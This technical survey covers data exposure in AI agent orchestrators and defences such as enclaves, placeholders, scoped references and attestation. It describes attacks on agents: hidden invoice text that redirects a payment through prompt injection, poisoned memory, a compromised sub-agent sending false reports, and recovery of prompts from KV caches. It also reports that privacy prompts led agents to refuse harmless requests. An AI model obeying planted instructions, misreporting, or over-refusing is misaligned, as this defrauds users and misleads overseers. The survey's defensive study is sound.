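# Protecting data in AI agent orchestration: secure enclaves, short-lived credentials and separated memory

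## How an agent orchestrator handles data, and who could read it

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the orchestrator, runs in a loop to carry out a task in several steps. The orchestrator assembles the text the model receives, calls tools for the model, stores memory and hands parts of the task to other agents. In doing so, it handles users' documents and credentials in readable form, which makes it an attractive target for anyone who wants to steal them.

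*MemLineage* (2026), a proposal for tracking where the entries in an agent's memory came from, describes an agent as a host process that runs a chat model in a loop and consults tools and memory between turns. The model only turns text into text, so it can't open a mailbox itself. It writes the name of a tool and its arguments, the orchestrator calls the tool, and the result goes into the model's next input. Tools are ordinary functions or services, often run by other companies.

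Vendors use different terms. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted agent service, uses "harness" for the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls, "session" for the log of everything that happened, and "sandbox" for where model-written code runs. The harness and session log together provide most of an orchestrator's functions.

### One invoice, many copies

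Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find a supplier's invoice in the mailbox, check the bank details in the supplier database and submit the payment. The assistant has one tool for each of these jobs. It also has a sub-agent, a second model loop with its own instructions, which reads the mail and reports what it finds.

The orchestrator first builds the context window, the text a model receives for one step. This text contains the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, the employee's request and anything relevant from memory. The orchestrator sends it to a model server and resends the accumulated text at each later step, so an email that a tool returned early in the task is usually included in every later call.

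The model server also holds a copy of the text in the form of numbers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it needs again whenever it produces a later token. The server stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, showed that someone who holds both the cache and the model's weights can recover the user's text. In their most widely applicable attack, the attacker runs candidate tokens through a local copy of the model, compares each resulting cache entry with the stolen one, keeps the token that matches and moves to the next position. Trying the model's most probable tokens first keeps the search short. Servers nonetheless almost always keep the cache unencrypted, because it can run to gigabytes and conventional encryption would slow down every answer.

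Next the orchestrator passes the search to the sub-agent, which has its own context window and KV cache. The sub-agent requests the mailbox tool, with the supplier's name in the arguments. The result contains the email, the text of the attached invoice and perhaps some unrelated messages that matched the search. The database lookup returns an account number. The payment call includes that number, the amount and a credential that can move money. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single party rarely controls all these components: a cloud company hosts the agent, a model provider supplies the model, tool providers run the services behind the tools, and the application's owner contributes the code and the sensitive inputs.

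The software also writes traces so that developers can see what went wrong when a run fails. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard for such records, has a field for the whole chat history, including tool arguments and results. The field is opt-in and comes with a warning that it probably contains sensitive user data. By contrast, a proposed code change on GitHub shows that traces in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, included potentially sensitive data, such as the inputs and outputs of tool calls, unless the developer turned this off.

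A session log keeps even more data. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log in Anthropic's service records every model call, tool call and result so that engineers can reconstruct a whole run. When the harness trims the context window to save space, the removed text stays in the log. This helps with long tasks, because nobody can predict which details a later step will need, but it also means that the supplier's bank details remain in storage after they are removed from the context window.

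Finally, the assistant may save a note for next time, such as the supplier's account number and that the employee approved the payment. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a test suite for attacks on agent memory, uses an email assistant that automatically saves memories from past conversations, and describes such designs as increasingly common.

Plaintext exposure means which data exist in readable form, in which components, for how long, and who could read them there. For the invoice it looks roughly like this:

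| Readable copy | Invoice data in it | How long it lasts | Who could read it, besides whoever runs the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Request, emails, account number | One model call, then again at each later step | The agent's developer, the model provider |
| KV cache | The same text, in recoverable form | Until the model server discards it | The model provider |
| Tool arguments and results | Search terms, invoice, payment order | The task, plus whatever the tool's owner retains | The owner of each tool |
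| Traces and session log | Potentially everything above | As long as the retention rules allow | Developers, support staff, a logging vendor |
| Long-term memory | Notes on the supplier and the payment | Across sessions, often with no end date | Later sessions of the agent, database administrators |
| Stored credentials | Access to mailbox, database and payments | Until they expire or someone revokes them | The orchestrator, and in some designs model-written code |

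### Why ordinary encryption leaves these copies readable

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry body, describes data as in transit when they are crossing a network, at rest when they are in storage, and in use when a program is processing them. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, explains that cloud services typically encrypt data in transit and at rest but decrypt them for processing. Even if the invoice is encrypted on the mail server's disk and on its way across the network, the orchestrator holds it as plain text while building the context window.

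The KV cache is less protected than the email. It speeds up processing, but large services also move it between machines and save it to storage. Luo and colleagues report that it is almost always in plaintext there too, so it can be unprotected in use, in transit and at rest.

Cryptographic methods can compute on data without revealing them, but they are still far too slow for agent orchestration, so for now some component has to hold the text in readable form while it works. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of hosted language models, cites PUMA, the first such cryptographic system tested on a model with 7 billion parameters. PUMA needed about five minutes per generated token. At that speed, an assistant that writes a few hundred tokens to pay an invoice would need more than a day.

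### Four adversaries

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, sorts attackers into four classes: external attackers, compromised co-tenants, malicious infrastructure operators and compromised agents.

The external attacker controls no machine in the system but can send an email. Suppose the invoice contains a line in white type stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the assistant should use a new account number. If the model obeys, it has followed text planted in its data as if it were an instruction, which is called prompt injection. This can happen because the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and Zhou and colleagues find no point at which current models enforce a difference in rank between them. *Containing the Autonomous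 Operator* (2026) notes that results from any tool re-enter the context and can steer later tool choices, so a line in an email can determine what the assistant sends to the payment service. In the 2025 EchoLeak exploit, which Forough and colleagues cite, one malicious email was enough to make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

A compromised co-tenant runs its own workload on the same hardware but does not control the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among its virtual machines. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) demonstrated one such attack on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models. Some GPUs did not clear a small, fast area called local memory between programs, so an attacker's program of fewer than ten lines could read what the victim's program had left there. On one AMD card, this leaked about 181 megabytes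 per query to a 7-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the model's answers with high accuracy. The attack captured the input to the model's final layer and recomputed the output from it, so Forough and colleagues are not quite right to describe the leak as leftover KV cache. It affected devices from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA confirmed that its devices were not affected, so the case is limited evidence about data centres that use NVIDIA chips.

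A co-tenant can also exploit shared caches. A request that begins with text already in the cache gets a faster answer, so an attacker can test guesses about someone else's prompt by timing the replies. Zhou and colleagues summarise a late 2024 audit of 17 commercial providers that detected prompt caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache across users.

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can extract this way. Luo and colleagues consider the timing attack impractical against modern servers, which typically match cached text in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker must guess a whole block at once. Yet *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attack called PromptPeek that reconstructs other users' prompts with only an ordinary user's access. The block size is a serious obstacle when the attacker knows nothing about the text, but presumably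 a smaller one when the text is a standard invoice form with only a few fields left to guess.

The infrastructure operator controls the hypervisor, the cloud management software and the hardware configuration. It can read unprotected memory and storage snapshots, which expose the data in every row of the table. An intruder who takes over the management software can read the same data, so the risk exists even if everyone at the cloud company is honest. Bodea and colleagues add that such an adversary can delay an agent's work and forge or replay messages. If the payment service does not check for duplicates, a replayed payment order pays the supplier twice.

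The model provider doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It may run its own machines, which makes it an infrastructure operator too, or rent them from a cloud company. Zhou and colleagues put providers and resellers in a separate class that can see all prompts and outputs. If the provider rents its machines, both it and the cloud company may be able to read the employee's invoice, and a measure that blocks one of them may not block the other.

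A compromised agent takes part in the task but has been taken over by an attacker or was malicious from the start. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studies a narrow version in which the attacker can alter only one sub-agent's context or the model name displayed for it. The attacker can't change permissions or tools, so every harmful action has to go through the orchestrator's own authority. In the invoice task, the mail-reading sub-agent might report that the supplier database is out of date and that the account number in the email is correct. If the orchestrator believes this report, it submits the fraudulent payment itself, with a valid credential.

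Forough and colleagues present the four classes in order of increasing strength. The top of that ranking seems doubtful, because the operator can read the memory of other virtual machines and a compromised sub-agent cannot. The classes also overlap, since the outsider's email with the white text can compromise a sub-agent.

### What sets agents apart from ordinary cloud services

Forough and colleagues argue that established cloud security protects agent orchestrators poorly, even though orchestrators run in containers, call web services and hold access tokens like much other cloud software.

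One reason is that data can change what the program does. In a conventional payment service, fixed code decides what happens to an invoice, whereas in an agent the model decides, based on text that includes the invoice. Attackers have long inserted commands into database queries through web forms, so the survey's claim that this has no meaningful analogue in older systems is slightly overstated. But programmers solved that problem by passing the query and the data to the database separately, and language models have no such separation.

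Conversation histories, caches, retrieved documents and memory entries also accumulate across sessions, often without a rule about which task they belong to. A planted instruction can therefore remain after the session in which the agent read it. In the threat model of *Trojan Hippo Bench*, reading a malicious message once is enough to place an instruction in memory, where it can influence many later sessions.

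The last difference is that no credential records the user's intent. When one conventional service calls another, it presents a token listing the operations it may perform. The assistant's payment token likewise proves that the assistant may submit payments, but not that the employee wanted this amount to go to this account. The employee's wish exists only as a sentence in the context window, and every agent along the way can misread or alter it. Forough and colleagues know of no standard mechanism that proves the final action stayed within what the user authorised. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, raised similar concerns when it announced guidance on agents jointly with five partner agencies, listing privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the new risks.

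### The protective measures

Industry has adopted some of these protections sooner than others. Microsoft's *Security* (2025), a chapter of a reference architecture for multi-agent systems, already limits short-term memory to a single conversation and redacts personal data from long-term memory, but it lists enclaves and fine-grained token scopes only under "Future Additions".

- Holding less readable data reduces what any of the four adversaries can obtain, because nobody can steal a bank statement that the orchestrator never fetched.
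- Enclaves, hardware-isolated environments whose memory the host's system software cannot read, are aimed at the infrastructure operator and give partial protection against a co-tenant, but they do not stop a model inside from following a planted instruction.
- Short-lived credentials, which expire within seconds to hours, limit how long an outsider or a compromised agent can use a stolen token, and a separate credential broker can keep tokens out of the model's sight altogether.
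- Memory compartments, parts of the stored state that only one user, session or tool may read or write, limit how far a compromised agent can reach and how far an outsider's planted text can spread.

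## Reducing how much readable data the orchestrator holds

Listing each piece of plaintext data, with where it is held, for how long and who could read it, helps to reduce exposure. In the invoice task, for example, the supplier's account number stays in the context window on the model server from the database lookup until the task ends, and the model provider and whoever runs its machines could read it there. A measure reduces exposure if it removes a piece of data, shortens the time it is held or leaves fewer parties able to read it.

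Encryption at rest stops someone who steals a disk from reading the data on it, but it doesn't protect the supplier's record while the assistant is working, because the database decrypts the record for any caller with permission, including the orchestrator.

### How much agents use without needing it

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks on working copies of a forum, a shop and a code-hosting site. Each task came with a chat or email thread in which only some of the private details were relevant to the task. Depending on the model, the agents typed an irrelevant private detail into the website in 10% to 46% of tasks. A prompt that explained what counts as sensitive, with worked examples, cut this to between 6% and 18%. It also lowered the task success rate by roughly two to six points, mostly because agents began to refuse harmless requests.

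The same researchers also asked the models whether it was acceptable to share each detail, and concluded that models leak more in practice than their answers suggest. Their comparison table seems to list task-success scores instead of privacy scores. With the privacy scores from their main results, the conclusion holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the two Llama models leaked less than their answers suggested.

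Tools also receive more data than they need. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three models on 20 everyday requests and found unnecessary sensitive data in 81% to 88% of the resulting tool calls. All three models titled a calendar entry "Couples Counseling", with the therapist's name, when "Appointment" would have been enough. Privacy instructions reduced the rate to 36% for GPT-4o, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3.

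These are 2024 models, but newer ones have related problems. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on web forms that asked for something the user had not supplied. Where a person might leave the field empty, the agents tended to search the user's account or files for the answer, picked up other details on the way and submitted some of those too. Unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%, although the forms contained no planted instructions, only helper text that made extra information sound useful. When the researchers told agents to use only authorised sources, task success fell to 30%, and the agents still disclosed something they should not have in 77% of the tasks they completed. Adding a check outside the model to inspect each field just before submission removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without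 lowering task success further. Such a check presumably needs a list of the fields a task requires, which is easy to write for a payment form but hard for an email.

All three studies count the data that agents disclosed. The orchestrators held more than that, since the agents in *AgentDAM* could read the whole thread in every task.

### Asking a narrower question

The surest way to keep the supplier's record out of the context window is not to fetch it. The database tool could offer a single function that takes a supplier's name and an account number and returns whether the two match. The stored number then reaches neither the model nor the logs, even if the model misbehaves. The tool has to limit attempts, because a compromised agent could otherwise test one account number after another. A "no" also gives less information than the record would, so if the supplier has two accounts, the employee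 will have to look into the mismatch.

The assistant can also limit the data it sends out. Li and Xu built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and rewrites the arguments of each call. It deletes optional fields, makes values less specific, shortens them or replaces them with dummy values. For example, a weather service receives "New York, NY" instead of the address of a cancer hospital. Of 20 test tasks, 16 still produced an equivalent result. The four failures were all map searches from which the program had removed the address. An account number in a payment order poses the same problem, because it is sensitive but the tool cannot work without it.

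### Placeholders for names and numbers

The model often has to link documents that mention the same supplier but doesn't need the supplier's name. Before the model receives a text, a program on the company's side can replace names, addresses and numbers with placeholders such as [SUPPLIER_1] or [ACCOUNT_1]. The company keeps the table that links placeholders to real values, and the program uses it to restore the values in the model's answer.

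This fails whenever the search misses something. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, ran existing open tools on 1,000 synthetic documents in Russian and 1,000 in UK English, such as contracts and business letters. The best tool in each language left at least one whole value readable in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the English ones. The best English tool hid 95% of identifiers and 89% of names, addresses and organisations, but an English document held about 26 such values. Even a tool that caught 98% of them would leave something readable in about four documents out of ten, if its misses were independent. Typing errors and unusual number formats made the results much worse, which is a concern for scanned invoices. Beskorovainyi's own tool left a whole value readable in under 0.5% of documents, but he developed it on documents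 from the same generator and did not test it on real ones.

*SurrogateShield*, a program that runs on the user's machine, replaces personal data with realistic fake values instead of bracketed labels and keeps only the fakes in the conversation history. It can replace only the data it detects, so it cannot support the unconditional guarantee in *SurrogateShield* (2026) that no real personal data leave the machine. Its detection matches or beats that of Presidio, a widely used open tool, but Presidio left a whole value readable in 61% of Beskorovainyi's English documents. Realistic fakes are also dangerous in payments if the program fails to restore the real values, because a bank will reject [ACCOUNT_1] but might accept a well-formed account number that belongs to a stranger.

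Hiding values also makes models less capable. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück et al., 2026) compared five models on eleven benchmarks with and without values replaced by numbered placeholders. Average scores fell by 2.3 to 6.9 points with placeholders, and the stronger models lost most. On a test of answering from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score dropped from 0.80 to 0.32. In one question the placeholders hid two exchange rates, $1.36 and $1.40 to the euro, and the model wrongly concluded that the euro had fallen. An assistant that cannot see amounts would likewise struggle to notice that an invoice exceeds the order. Some of the loss came from needless masking, such as replacing the Earth and the Sun in a question about eclipses, so a more careful tool should lower scores less.

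The form of the replacement matters a great deal when an agent has to act on it. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) tested four models on 200 tasks that involved files and commands. With generic redaction, success fell to 2.5%. Placeholders that named the type of data raised it to between 20.5% and 38.5%, and replacements that kept the shape of the original, such as the end of a file path or the format of a key, raised it to between 89.5% and 100%. *MemPrivacy* (2026) describes a similar pattern for stored memories, which stay more useful when the placeholders state a type. But keeping the shape also reveals information. For example, a path that still ends in a folder called "legal" and a PDF reveals that the company has a legal document it wants to hide.

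### References that only a tool can resolve

The payment service cannot pay [ACCOUNT_1], so something has to put the real account number back before the call. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (Li, Cai et al., 2026) describes a local program that does this throughout a task. The program gives the model a reference such as h7, which the model uses as the argument in a tool call. Just before the call runs, the program replaces h7 with the real value. It also replaces any private values in the result before the model sees it.

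In a test on hospital records, irreversible masking kept leaks below 1%, but only 45% to 59% of attempts ran successfully. With references, 88% to 92% succeeded, and leaks stayed at or below 1%. A shopping test showed why the last step is necessary, because masking alone still leaked in up to 23% of trials when search results carried the hidden terms back to the model. References that hid only the sensitive part of each field leaked in up to 12%, presumably because the small local model that chose what to hide missed some of it. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) applied locally resolved references to agents that operate phone apps from screenshots. On tasks that depended on such references, completions rose from 8 to 17 out of 30 in one setting and from 7 to 20 out of 30 in another.

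*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) illustrates the idea with an invoice. A gateway stores the document and gives the agent a reference, INV_42, with a short summary of the supplier, amount and due date. The reference works only for one caller, in one session, for a limited time and for named destinations. When the agent proposes sending INV_42 to an approver, a separate program checks the request and fetches the document. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore gets a reference that the agent cannot use to retrieve the invoice.

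Data leaked in 3.2% of 496 attack scenarios, compared with 94% without protection. In a small comparison without the references but with the checks on outgoing actions still in place, messages between agents leaked in 5 of 24 cases, so the references themselves provide much of the protection. The full system also lowered success on ordinary tasks from 70.1% to 60.8% on a separate benchmark.

The summary is a deliberate release of data under fixed rules, which keep at most eight fields at each level, cut each text after 512 characters, and replace email addresses and account numbers with tokens. Many covering emails are shorter than 512 characters, so the agent would receive almost all of their prose.

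References also leave the invoice readable in the gateway and in the tool that resolves them. A company gains most if it runs the gateway itself and rents only the model. If one cloud company hosts everything, its operators can read the gateway's memory instead.

### One key per record

A gateway that stores every invoice is an attractive target, but encrypting each invoice with its own key limits what a thief can read. The gateway generates a random data key for each invoice and encrypts the invoice with it. A key-management service then encrypts the data key under a master key that never leaves the service, and the gateway stores the encrypted invoice and encrypted data key together. To read the invoice, the payment tool sends the encrypted data key to the service, which checks the tool's identity, records the request and returns the decrypted data key. Some services can also require the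 caller to be an attested enclave.

With this arrangement, the orchestrator can carry an invoice from the mail tool to the payment tool without being able to read it. Only the payment tool decrypts the invoice, perhaps for a fraction of a second. A stolen data key opens only one invoice. The protection disappears if the orchestrator has permission to request keys, which developers may be tempted to grant so that the model can see the document.

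Keys also make deletion practical. Copies of an encrypted invoice end up in backups and replicas that are hard to track down, but if the company destroys the key, every copy becomes unreadable at once. The encrypted data key is usually stored beside the invoice, so each backup contains it too, and the master key can still decrypt it. The company therefore has to destroy the master key, which exists only inside the key service. If it has created a separate master key for each supplier or employee, it can do this without losing the rest of its data.

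### How logs bring the text back

Destroying a key does not protect text that a program has already decrypted and written elsewhere. Such text can survive even in a service that discards its raw data, such as Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's assistant for investigating faults in cloud systems. According to Microsoft's *Security Overview*, the service discards the full results of each query after processing them, but it saves the conversation, including tool messages that may contain excerpts or summaries of those results. Conversations remain until someone deletes them manually. Uploaded files and generated reports last as long as the conversation they belong to, while memory files and summaries of past investigations persist across sessions. The service also sends traces of conversations and tool calls to the customer's monitoring account.

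Microsoft encrypts all of this at rest, but an authorised reader of the conversation still sees the same content. An invoice assistant built the same way would discard the database's response but might indefinitely keep a message that quotes the account number from it.

Other copies come from features that make agents reliable and fast. An orchestrator that saves checkpoints so a long task can resume after a crash may write the whole context window to disk at every step. The KV cache adds another copy on the model server. Xia and Park note that providers may retain or log transcripts even when a customer has opted out of training. They also describe an access key that unexpectedly entered an agent's session log when a debugging command listed the running programs, because one program's command line contained the key.

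Where the replacement happens therefore matters as much as how well it works. If a program replaces sensitive values with placeholders before a tool's output reaches the orchestrator, the placeholders carry through to the context window, traces, checkpoints and caches. If it filters only what goes to the model provider, the company's own logs still contain the originals.

Users may also be unable to find what they want to delete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited commercial assistants including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. It compared the memory page that users see with the assistants' answers to questions about particular personal attributes. The answers contained 21% more stored information than the page displayed.

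### Keeping enough to investigate misuse

Suppose the assistant pays a fraudster, and the real supplier complains six weeks later. Investigators want to know what was in the email, which text the model received and whether the employee approved this account. If the company erased its logs after a week, it can't answer these questions or tell whether the same trick worked on other invoices. But keeping every conversation for a year means that an intruder could steal a year of bank details.

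One compromise is to store the record of events separately from the content. The permanent log records when each tool ran, on whose behalf, with which reference and with what outcome. It can also hold a fingerprint of the account number, so that investigators can search for other payments to the same account. The fingerprint needs a secret key, because an attacker could reverse a plain hash by hashing every possible eight-digit number and comparing the results. The company keeps the emails and model inputs in a second store, encrypted under keys that it destroys after a fixed period. Opening an entry there requires a stated reason and a second person's approval.

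The fixed period should be longer than it usually takes to discover fraud. For invoices, that probably means some months, since a supplier may wait until one or two payment deadlines have passed before complaining. A weakness of this compromise is that an event log alone won't reveal an attack that depended on the exact wording of an email. The log will show only a normal lookup followed by a normal payment.

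### Text that the model has to read

Narrow questions, placeholders and references work best on fields with a known meaning, but much of what an assistant handles is prose. A supplier might write that the March delivery was short, that a colleague agreed to a discount and that the enclosed invoice replaces the previous one. The model has to read those sentences to work out what to pay, and removing the names leaves most of the confidential commercial information in them. Detectors of personal data also miss some sensitive details. Li and Xu point out that the name of a cancer hospital suggests a diagnosis but matches no pattern for personal data.

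In principle, a model could compute on text that stays encrypted. With homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the input, the server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers, and the user decrypts the answer. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) explains that a server that sees only the encrypted values cannot feasibly infer the contents. The operations are slow, and language model steps other than addition and multiplication need approximations.

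Forough and colleagues put the overhead of cryptographic methods at two to four orders of magnitude, and recent systems suggest it may be even higher. Themis, an open-source system from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), runs a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on encrypted text. It needed 366 seconds to process a short, 128-token input on one NVIDIA H100, four and a half times faster than an earlier system on the same hardware. Without encryption, the chip should need about a hundredth of a second, so the slowdown is more than ten-thousandfold. Writing an answer takes longer still. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per generated token on a GPU, so even at the fastest rate a 200-token reply would take over four hours.

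Faster encryption would solve only part of the problem. The orchestrator has to read the model's output to call the right tool, so it would need either the decryption key or the user's device to decrypt every step. The payment service needs the account number unencrypted. The usual security model also assumes that the server's operator may try to learn from the data it sees but won't alter the agreed computation. A provider that can't read prompts also can't screen them for misuse, unless the screening runs on encrypted text too, as *HE-Guardrail* proposes.

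## How secure enclaves and remote attestation work, and what they cost

An enclave hides the invoice from the people running the machine because the processor decrypts the data inside its own chip. The processor then computes on the data at nearly normal speed, avoiding the slowdown of homomorphic encryption, but the company has to trust the chip's manufacturer and all the software inside the enclave.

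### How the processor protects memory

A server's main memory sits on chips outside the processor, where the hypervisor can normally read it. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, an article on the trade-offs between enclaves and computing on encrypted data, explains that in an enclave, a unit on the processor encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it when it returns. An administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext, while the processor works on the unencrypted values.

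SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that a small security processor on the same chip as the main processor creates a random key for each virtual machine and passes it to the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor can't reach. Whenever the virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers, which might include part of an account number.

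Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering, because the hypervisor controls which physical memory backs each address in the virtual machine. It could save an encrypted page, wait until the assistant has recorded the payment, and then restore the old page. The page would decrypt correctly, and the assistant might pay the invoice again. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The processor checks the table during memory accesses and raises a fault if the hypervisor has remapped or replaced a page.

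The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs, so it can delay or stop the assistant, and it can observe how long operations take. Data that leave the enclave need their own encryption, such as TLS for network connections. AMD's design also assumes that nobody attaches probes to the running machine, an assumption that researchers have already exploited. Asad and colleagues point out that the cloud company usually runs the hypervisor and also houses the hardware. The customer therefore has to trust the company not to tamper with the hardware, even while distrusting its hypervisor.

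### From measurement to key release

Encrypted memory doesn't help if the cloud company starts an ordinary virtual machine instead, or alters the orchestrator before launching it. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software an enclave loaded, lets the customer detect both before sending any data. Suppose the key-management service should release an invoice's key only to an approved version of the payment software. On AMD hardware, the procedure could run as follows:

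1. While the virtual machine loads, the security processor computes a running hash. For each page of memory, it combines the previous result with the page's contents, address, type and access permissions: hᵢ = SHA-384(hᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ). The last value is the measurement. It changes if anyone alters a single byte or loads the pages in a different order.
2. The key service, which acts as the verifier, sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave creates a key pair for the connection, hashes the random number together with the public key, and passes this hash to the security processor.
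3. The security processor writes a report that contains the hash, the measurement, the firmware version and the security settings, and signs it. It derives the signing key from the firmware version and a secret that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows AMD's certificates from the signing key up to AMD's root key, of which it keeps its own copy. It also checks that AMD hasn't revoked the certificate.
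5. The verifier examines the contents of the report. The measurement has to match the approved software, the firmware has to be recent enough, debugging has to be off, and the hash has to match the random number and the public key.
6. If every check succeeds, the service sends the invoice's key over the connection that ends inside the enclave.

A valid signature shows only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. Without the version check, an attacker could run old firmware with a known flaw, and without the random number, they could resend last month's report. If the report didn't include the public key, the attacker could forward a genuine report from one machine and receive the invoice's key on another.

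The company has to calculate the approved measurement in advance. This requires a build process that produces the same bytes every time, since even a different timestamp in a file changes the measurement. The company can also sign the expected measurement and supply it with the virtual machine. If the software doesn't match, the security processor aborts the launch before the altered code can run.

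In a typical setup, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the startup files and the processor's initial state. It doesn't cover files that the virtual machine opens later or code that it downloads, unless the measured software checks them. The measurement also doesn't change if an attacker breaks in later. Software with a matching measurement can still be flawed. For example, an orchestrator that obeys instructions planted in an email will still pass attestation.

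GPUs need their own attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for NVIDIA's chips. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report. The GPU generates the signing key at startup and certifies it with an identity key built into the device. The software then verifies the certificates and compares the measurements in the report with reference values from NVIDIA. The processor and the GPU also agree on a key to encrypt the traffic between them. In the researchers' own system, a separate service releases secrets only after checking the application and the reports from both the virtual machine and the GPU.

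### What the platforms enclose

Everything inside an enclave belongs to its trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. The comparison below draws mainly on Forough and colleagues, who describe the size of each base in words rather than lines of code.

| Platform | What it encloses | Software in the trusted computing base | Main limits for an agent |
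|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program, such as the code that handles credentials | The enclosed code and Intel's firmware; the smallest base of the five | Little protected memory, slow entry and exit, no protection on the GPU |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The guest operating system, every program in the virtual machine, and Intel's TDX module | Little separation between programs inside |
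| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The guest operating system, every program in the virtual machine, and the security processor's firmware | Virtual machines can't share encrypted memory, because each has its own key |
| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm | The guest operating system, its programs and Arm's supporting firmware | Agent uses exist mostly as research prototypes |
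| NVIDIA confidential GPUs (H100 and later) | The GPU's memory and computation | GPU firmware and driver, plus a protected virtual machine on the processor | Depends on TDX, SEV-SNP or a similar platform |

Arm CCA, TDX and SEV-SNP all exclude the hypervisor from the trusted computing base. Forough and colleagues say Arm CCA has a smaller base because of this exclusion, but it doesn't give Arm an advantage over the other two.

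The confidential GPU matters most for the invoice's text. If only the CPU has an enclave, the orchestrator's memory is safe from the infrastructure operator, but the model weights and the KV cache become readable as soon as they reach the GPU.

Developers had to adapt their programs to run in SGX. According to *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, confidential virtual machines arose because users wanted to avoid that work. A company can move an existing orchestrator into a confidential virtual machine without changing its code, but the enclave then includes an entire operating system and everything installed on it. SGX therefore seems the better choice for anyone who wants a small trusted computing base.

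Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators of Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their cloud software, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read the data there. They can do this without breaking the hardware protection, because the software inside the virtual machine provides this access as an ordinary management function. ENCLAVEX therefore measures the application separately from the virtual machine, gives decryption keys only to that application and disables the functions that would copy its memory to a file. The guest operating system still has to enforce these restrictions, so it remains in the trusted computing base.

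A service's name doesn't show what it protects. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* classes Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as mostly software-based and notes that they don't encrypt memory. A customer who wants protection against someone copying the server's memory needs to check that the service encrypts it.

### What confidential computing costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements on recent hardware. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits if the measured slowdown is small. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection withstands an attack. They also left out the time taken by attestation and by starting a confidential virtual machine.

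Their paired design is a strength. They ran each workload with and without protection on the same server, with the same disks, model files and NVIDIA B200 GPUs, changing only the GPU's confidential mode and the virtual machine's TDX protection. They also restarted the machine between runs, after a GPU left in a bad state by earlier work had made a 2% overhead look like 16%.

Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, whereas some stock configurations lost 30 to 40%:

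| Workload | Throughput lost, or time added for training |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched server software, model with 72 billion parameters | About 1% across typical request lengths, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, model with 229 billion parameters | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model | About 3% |
| One GPU, unmodified SGLang server, model with 8 billion parameters | 34 to 39% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10 to 13% in most setups, 24% in one that used lower-precision numbers |

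Most of the loss on the unmodified server came from the GPU waiting for data to be copied. After each step, a model server copies the new tokens from the GPU to the CPU. SGLang, a widely used server program, normally does this while the GPU works on the next step. Confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy to finish, and at the highest load its utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread lets the GPU work during the copy again.

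The two single-GPU rows in the table aren't a clean before-and-after comparison, because the patched result comes from a model nine times larger, for which a fixed delay matters less. But the researchers also timed the fix on its own, and it cut the interval between tokens from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

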